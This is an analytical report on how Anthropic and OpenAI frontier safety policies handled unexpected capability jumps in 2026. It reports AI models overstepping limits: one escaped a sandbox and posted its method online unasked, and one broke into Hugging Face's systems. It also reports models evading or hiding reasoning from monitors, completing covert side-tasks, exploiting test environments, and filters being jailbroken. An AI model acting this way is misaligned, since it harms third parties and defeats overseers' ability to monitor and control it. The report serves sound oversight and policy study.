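The following figures are illustrative. They assume a fourfold buffer (B = 4) and tests three months apart.

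| | Ability doubles every 6 months | Ability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the buffer | 12 months | 6 months |
| Time left to build safeguards | 9 months | 3 months |
| Life of the buffer after a sudden twofold jump | 6 months | 3 months |
| Time left to build safeguards after the jump | 3 months | None |

A sudden jump by a factor of J shortens the buffer's life by d × log₂(J) months, where d is the doubling time in months. A twofold jump halves the life of a fourfold buffer, and a fourfold jump uses up all of it. The buffer runs out soonest when faster growth and a sudden jump occur together. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a fourfold buffer lasts 9.4 months without a jump. If tests are six months apart, the company has less than three and a half months to build safeguards.

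Abilities have no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what a fourfold buffer in hacking skill would mean. Anthropic's first policy avoided this problem by setting a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. In a later footnote, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate a sixfold buffer would last almost ten months, and at double the rate of progress it would last about five.

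Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not give confident predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its sabotage risk assessment.

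Google DeepMind still uses alarms of this kind, which it calls alert thresholds. It designs them to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This definition accounts for the time between tests but does not explicitly account for the time needed to build safeguards. The company can test more often or move the alarm if progress speeds up. It can also move the alarm after a model sets it off, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant.

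### Gaps in the rules

Companies have the most discretion over dangers for which their policies set no threshold. Suppose an Anthropic model in internal use became much better at hacking and at nothing else. The RSP would require a public analysis only if Anthropic decided that the gain greatly increased the risk of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it did, because a model skilled at hacking is well placed to commit sabotage, but the policy would not require that conclusion. OpenAI promises to review its tracked categories when it learns significant new information, and Google DeepMind says it continues to look for new areas of risk, but neither sets a deadline for adding a threshold.

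Safety policies are also weaker for models that developers don't plan to release. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. Its rules on automated research and misalignment also cover high-risk internal deployment, but not further development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers important agents deployed only internally, and it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

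Safety policies are harder to apply to a research prototype, such as the one involved in OpenAI's July 2026 break-in, because the company may be testing it without having deployed it to anyone. OpenAI assesses models during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage, but those forecasts miss unplanned gains. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a related criticism from Nathan Calvin, who argues that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

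Companies can still do more than their rules require. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the release of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It also limited staff use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring, and planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time".

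Even a policy with a threshold in the right field may not list the safeguards that a model reaching it would need. Google DeepMind may choose the measures only when a model reaches the threshold, because it cannot always anticipate what will work. Anthropic stopped listing controls for future capability levels because it found such lists "overly rigid". For several of the most serious dangers, its policy now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what competitors do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies flexibility as the fundamental principle of the policy's design. Flexibility helps when a danger takes an unexpected form, but it also means the company must design its safeguards while the buffer is running out.

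OpenAI has not specified its safeguards for Critical models either, but its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of such a model until it has. OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level, so a sudden gain would matter most if it came before the update. If OpenAI then treated the threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out, an inconclusive test would be enough to stop development. This gives the company a good reason to specify the safeguards early. If it has not, it will be strongly tempted to interpret unclear results as showing that the model is below the threshold.

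## What did Anthropic do when a general model proved able to attack software?

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities, and worried about what such a model might do inside the company's own systems. Previously, staff could use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours, and only a small group could test it.

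During those 24 hours, a team from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of employees' coding requests to see how the model would respond. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and it refused. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals, although the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and the company gave its staff access to the model on 24 February 2026.

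The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher in charge. The model escaped and emailed the researcher, then, without being told to, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

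Anthropic said the reviewers had struggled to simulate the long working sessions in which such behaviour appears. They were also too few to reproduce the variety of everyday use, and the deadline led them to focus on the most blatant failures. The company still thought the review worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models.

The reviewers were mainly looking for misbehaviour by the model itself, but Anthropic decided to withhold it because of what other people could do with it. Over about a month of testing, a small team used the model to search widely used software for unknown flaws. The model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April, six weeks after staff first got access, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public.

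### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to defenders so they could find and repair flaws before other developers had models with the same skill. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms of access limited them to security work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

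Anthropic monitored the partners' use but blocked none of it, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. For a general release, it planned to block clearly malicious uses, such as building computer worms, and most requests to write exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. These blocks would also shut out many legitimate security researchers.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The delays now came from checking flaws, reporting them and getting repairs installed, rather than from finding them.

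### The size of the jump

One comparison used Mozilla's Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found many crashes in version 147, and Mozilla had since fixed the underlying flaws. Testers sorted the crashes into 50 groups and asked each model to turn one into a working exploit. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to a place that the browser's code should never be able to reach. Testers ran five attempts for each group, for a total of 250.

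Anthropic had earlier found that Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway to another 29.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a short description | 67% | 83% |
| Average progress through AISI's simulated network attack | 16 of 32 steps | 22 of 32 steps |
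| Complete takeovers of open-source programs, in about 7,000 runs | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

The 181 successes are evidence of reliability more than breadth, because almost all of them used the same two flaws, which Mythos Preview picked out wherever it started. When testers removed those two flaws, it still did better than earlier models. Anthropic says it exploited four different flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, the layer that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a success did not amount to breaking into a real user's machine. In separate work, the model once got past all of a browser's isolation.

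AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's network simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

AISI's figures for the model rose after the announcement. In April, the model had finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and had failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control system. By June, AISI reported that it had finished the attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten, in results that Anthropic published with its next model. The April figures understated what the model could do, whether the increase came from a later version of it or from better testing. No model had yet completed a newer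 simulation that included basic defences such as antivirus software.

### Had Anthropic planned for this?

Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." The word "explicitly" allows for some training on related tasks. Even if the statement is entirely accurate, Anthropic had good reason to foresee these capabilities without aiming for them.

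AI models were rapidly getting better at hacking before Mythos Preview, and earlier Claude models were already finding real flaws. Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. In June, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as continuing a long-term trend it had been warning about for some time.

The table shows that the trend broke in exploit writing, where models went from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time. Reproducing known flaws improved from 67% to 83%, a large but unremarkable gain between two models. The passage of a few months doesn't explain the jump in exploit writing. When Anthropic repeated the Firefox test in June, Claude Opus 4.8, a later but less capable model, wrote working exploits in only 8.8% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview.

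The best evidence that Anthropic had not planned for a jump of this size is that in April it had no filters it trusted for a general release. It would have had them ready if it had expected a model this good at writing exploits. Instead, it planned to try out new filters on a less dangerous Opus model first. The early warning signs that led to the 24-hour review also concerned general ability, with no mention of hacking.

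### A decision outside the policy

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Anthropic states that this decision, its strongest known response to an unplanned capability gain, "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", even though the company wrote that policy to govern dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against the policy's thresholds, which cover weapons, sabotage and automated research but not cyberattacks, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the risk from new weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The thresholds alone gave the company little reason to hold the model back.

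Anthropic knowingly left a cyber threshold out of its policy. When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said that cyber operations "require significant investigation", as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Eighteen months later the policy still had no cyber threshold. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it may have doubted that hacking belonged in that class. That view is defensible for most cyberattacks, but it is harder to reconcile with the launch announcement of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

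Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, in two tiers. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still needs people to carry out a large operation. A model in the upper tier can run whole operations by itself, develop new attack methods and adapt to keep its foothold.

In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5, which matched or beat Mythos Preview on the company's own cyber tests, in the lower tier. By that standard, Mythos Preview belonged there too. The classification is reasonable, since no model had beaten even a lightly defended network in AISI's tests. But it means Anthropic considered a lower-tier model too dangerous for general release, so the threshold for the upper tier was too high to help the company decide when to stop.

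The policy did allow the decision. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement, clarified that Anthropic remained free to take measures such as pausing development even where the policy did not require them. The company said that readers of version 3.0 had found this point unclear and that the substance was unchanged. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than five weeks by then, so executives may have been thinking about the decision to withhold it, but nothing published connects the clarification to that decision.

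The decision to withhold Mythos Preview depended on executives who wanted to withhold it, and no rule bound them to make the same choice about the next model. A defender of the policy could argue that it still worked as intended, because written thresholds are a minimum and a responsible company does more when circumstances demand it. Anthropic did do more, at some sacrifice. The weakness of this argument is that a minimum matters most when a company would prefer to do less.

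### The charge that the warning was marketing

When Anthropic called its model too dangerous to sell, it was also advertising how powerful the model was. It gave access to some of the world's largest technology companies, which would pay for the model once their free credits ran out. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, and outsiders could check little of it, because more than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed and the company could not safely describe them.

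Anthropic offered several ways to check its claims. It described a few repaired flaws in detail, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It published cryptographic fingerprints for many of the others so that it can later prove it had the findings in April. It also hired outside security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases, according to Carlini and colleagues.

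AISI's tests are the best answer to the charge, because a government institute gains nothing from sales of the model. AISI found that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it had tested, but left open whether it could break into well-defended systems. Anthropic may well have welcomed the publicity, but the capability was real, and the company gave up sales to the general public to limit access.

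The speed of the public release gave the sceptics a better argument. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after treating existing safeguards as insufficient.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made "safe for general use".

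Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic rated that model above every model it had previously offered to all customers. Vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, get Mythos 5 with the relevant filters switched off, and everyone else gets Fable 5.

Fable 5 has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers and work on building rival frontier models. For cybersecurity, a simple detector screens all traffic using the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. When an exchange is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up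 a substitute.

The filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts on an exploit-writing benchmark, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8. It also chose broad filters over precise ones to launch sooner, so they flag some harmless work.

The safety of this design depends on how hard the filters are to get around. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its ordinary safeguards. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts against very similar filters, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. AISI's testers, however, got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and after about two more days they sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack. They had not reliably extracted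 a complete attack, but they were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the release was largely due to the company "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. The contest had received its 100,000 attempts by 5 June, so the filters must have been close to finished when Anthropic wrote this. The company may have been waiting for the last results. But it had never published a standard for how robust the filters had to be, so outsiders could not tell what had changed in that week.

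### The forced withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

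The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around the filters, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could find them without a bypass.

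Anthropic aimed to make narrow jailbreaks of little use and make universal ones take a lot of resources to develop, but it had never promised that its filters were unbreakable. It meant to catch the remaining jailbreaks through monitoring, and had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days for that purpose. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law and based on technical facts.

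Anthropic's argument about the technical facts is plausible, but the government never published its side, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified. The dispute was also hard to settle because neither side had a published test for what counted as safe enough. Anthropic had used its own judgment to decide when to withhold the capability and when to release it, and the government then used its own judgment to reverse the release. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

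### What lasted

Anthropic amended its safety policy three times between the announcement of Mythos Preview and 8 July. The first amendment gave more powers to the trust that helps oversee the company, and the second revised the threshold for new weapons. The third produced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect a week after the two models returned. That version still has no threshold for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which caused Anthropic to withhold a model, so the response lag in the policy itself has not yet ended.

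The company's practice changed much more. Anthropic continued to offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to vetted users after the emergency that led to this split had ended. In October, it moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of the three tiers of its access programme for security professionals, which also covers future models. Anthropic will therefore already have a system of filters and vetting in place for the next model with a similar skill, and it can tighten or relax that system without amending its safety policy.

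## What did OpenAI change after its models exceeded expectations in 2026?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, unlike Anthropic's safety policy, already had a threshold for cyberattacks when two OpenAI models turned out more capable than expected in the summer of 2026. In July, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model that took no part in the break-in, had reached Critical, the framework's highest level of cyberattack capability. The framework contained little that applied to the research model. It covered Astra, but OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards that a Critical model would need.

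### Safeguards that began at release

OpenAI tests a model's hacking skill with many of the usual protections switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July evaluation ran without the instructions, classifiers and automatic reviewers that restrict released models. The company later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during such tests, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

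OpenAI ran this evaluation without those protections and without its automated monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. It used the monitors mainly on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

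The framework gave OpenAI little reason to do more. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High rather than Critical for cyberattacks. If the research model belonged at the same level, the framework allowed OpenAI to give it a hacking test with fewer safeguards than ChatGPT has.

OpenAI had recently learned from another internal model that its tests could miss important failures. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026, describes limited staff use of this model, which was trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

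### What existed when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes limits on development and deployment that depend on a model's level of risk. OpenAI could not further develop a model that crossed the Critical threshold, according to *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may continue developing such a model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks of development.

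In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having High cyberattack capability. Six months later, after testing Astra for a few days, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

By then OpenAI had had more than two and a half years to prepare for a Critical model. It had defined the danger, filtered for misuse by customers, and monitored selected training runs. It also had sandboxes (sealed environments for running a model's code), but these had just failed in July. It did not monitor all of Astra's work, and much of its research was not isolated strongly enough. OpenAI was therefore better prepared to release a dangerous model than to develop one, even though the special requirement of the Critical level applies to development.

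The 7 August announcement filled in many of the missing requirements. OpenAI said it was restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, isolating its test environments and better protecting its weights. It had also begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It paused any Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to safer environments.

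Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. That is largely right, because OpenAI had a written rule that applied to Astra, whereas Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview by a decision outside its policy. But OpenAI had not managed to update the framework beforehand. It specified the missing safeguards in a blog post while it was already working out which projects could continue, rather than halting all work on Astra.

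On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5. Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

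The published evidence covers only a few hardened systems, but one of the two ways to meet the Critical threshold requires many. So OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or interpreted the threshold cautiously.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first alarm. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In a test of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July incident that gave models the chance to attack off-limits infrastructure instead of solving their task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

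However, Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen such evasion mainly when it instructs the model to hide, but its new safety measures depend heavily on those monitors.

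### The pauses and what they cost

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored these tasks one by one. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

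OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took.

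OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the pause came at great cost and delayed its frontier research, but gave no dollar figure. It kept training at a smaller scale and used those runs to check its safeguards. Anthropic says its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

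### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

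OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. For every 100 units a monitored model uses, the monitors use about 20 more, or a sixth of the combined total. Unmonitored work requires no extra computing, so The Next Web overstated the share when it called it "a fifth of the machine". Monitoring still takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI has to keep supplying it after a temporary pause would have ended.

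The 30-minute rule also changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its test agents, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could establish that nothing was wrong.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity to check whether the new system would have helped in July. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the incident closely while improving its monitors, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

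### The September halt

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October.

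The new monitoring worked in September, but the isolation failed despite two months of work to strengthen it. OpenAI had also set AI agents to attack its own training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of the few services that OpenAI had kept with limited internet access for purposes such as logging.

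In October, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without internet access. Its agents now practise on a stored collection of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company plans to keep this rule until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what improvements would be enough.

OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. Individual research teams no longer have to build their own way to shut a model down. Any long delay in stopping a model would now come from the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act.

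### Safety cases and reviews

During the September halt, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

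The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor their models. For example, OpenAI recommends penalising models that exploit their test environments, and storing records of their activity where nobody can alter them. It also proposes alerts that automatically pause a training run before it causes harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

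By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its approach included a safety review before research, internal deployment and release. It had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A review before internal deployment could catch a model like July's before staff start using it widely, but a research prototype can cause harm before that review, so OpenAI still needs to isolate and monitor prototypes during research.

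### How deep the changes went

| Step | Date in 2026 | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | After the July incident | Exception |
| Largest reinforcement learning run held back | Until 28 August | Exception |
| Astra work below the new security standard paused | From 7 August | Existing rule applied |
| Wider monitoring and the 30-minute rule | August | Amendment |
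| Training and evaluation of the most capable models halted | 20 September to 1 October | Exception |
| No internet access in frontier training | October | Amendment, for an open-ended period |
| Safety documentation and a review before each stage | September to November | Amendment, partly unfinished |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | By November | Exception |

Some of the pauses affected several models, but they count as exceptions because they set no rule for later ones. The amendments changed OpenAI's working rules but not the text of the Preparedness Framework.

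OpenAI also stopped assuming that a model below Critical is much less dangerous in the laboratory than when customers use it. The company now requires monitoring during development even for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rates only High. It also no longer relies on sandboxes alone to contain its most capable models.

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and reporters at the briefing described this as a rewrite. There was no sign of a new version by early December, more than four months after the company discovered the July incident. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its rules on safety cases.

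There is a reasonable argument for waiting to write a new framework, because OpenAI tightened its rules on internet access in August and had to tighten them again in October, so a framework written in August would soon have been out of date. But the delay leaves important rules scattered across blog posts, and OpenAI can drop a practice described only in a post more easily than a commitment in its main policy. OpenAI could also use a new framework to settle what evidence would allow it to relax the rules.

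### Missed warnings and a late pause

Critics argue that OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw test agents reaching the internet without permission, but the company did not begin stopping the evaluation until 19 July, about seven weeks later and 22 days after the 27 June alert. In early July, security staff opened an incident and fixed the problems they knew about, and testing resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not understand what the agents' earlier behaviour meant.

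OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the accompanying blog post, it says they should have. The company is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the failure in early July better than extra computing power for monitoring would, because OpenAI already had important information that did not reach decision-makers.

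The way OpenAI trained its models may also have contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company for treating the failure as mostly mundane and for leaving its employees' reasoning out of the technical report. The omission is serious because outsiders cannot tell why the staff on call let the evaluation continue on 27 June. The new 30-minute rule would have required them to stop if they were unsure whether the activity was harmless, but if they thought it was harmless, they might have dismissed an alert under that rule too.

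Critics also complained that OpenAI disclosed incidents too slowly. On 16 September, it introduced a process for reporting misaligned behaviour to the public, sometimes before it has finished investigating. It disclosed six earlier incidents at the same time, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. In one, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The upload was much less serious than the break-in, but OpenAI had seen a model take an unapproved action online about nine months before the break-in happened.

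Some of the concern about haste comes from inside OpenAI. Kai Chen, its new head of alignment research, said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed". By then OpenAI had released Astra, less than a month after the first alarm. It did delay parts of Astra's development and release while it built safeguards, and it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. It has not published a fixed standard that would let outsiders check that judgment.

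OpenAI denies that the July break-in alone drove the changes, telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but part of a broader tightening as models improve. In its 26 August post, the company gave both the incident and Astra's capabilities as reasons, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

State officials have started their own inquiries. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

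### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In 2023, OpenAI's first framework established a Preparedness team to work on catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded this team at the end of July 2026, shortly after the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and described the change as part of a streamlining effort before a stock market listing.

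OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on 18 August, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

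Neither side disputes that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks. Splitting the work could help because the people assessing a risk work more closely with those building the models. It could also make it harder for staff to notice a problem outside every team's area, or to oppose a release that their own team wants.

OpenAI still raised the alarm about Astra a week or so after the reorganisation. But The Next Web points out that the company has not said who made that decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new arrangement worked or a few executives stepped in.

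## Do developers respond better when the capability was forecast?

Anthropic and OpenAI each set a threshold for help with biological weapons long before any of their models came near it, and worked out at least roughly which safeguards such a model would need. When their models approached the threshold in 2025, both companies announced safeguards on the day they released the models. Anthropic also set an early threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but that forecast helped much less.

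### Biology in 2025

Anthropic's first RSP, in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next level of danger. In October 2024 the company tied ASL-3 to a specific ability, requiring those safeguards for any model that could "meaningfully assist someone with a basic technical background" in making or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks*.

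When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged that ASL-2 protections were enough but acknowledged that its next models might need more. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then began putting ASL-3 protections in place in anticipation. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 as its first ASL-3 model.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer show that the model was far enough below it, as its policy required. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that someone could try to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

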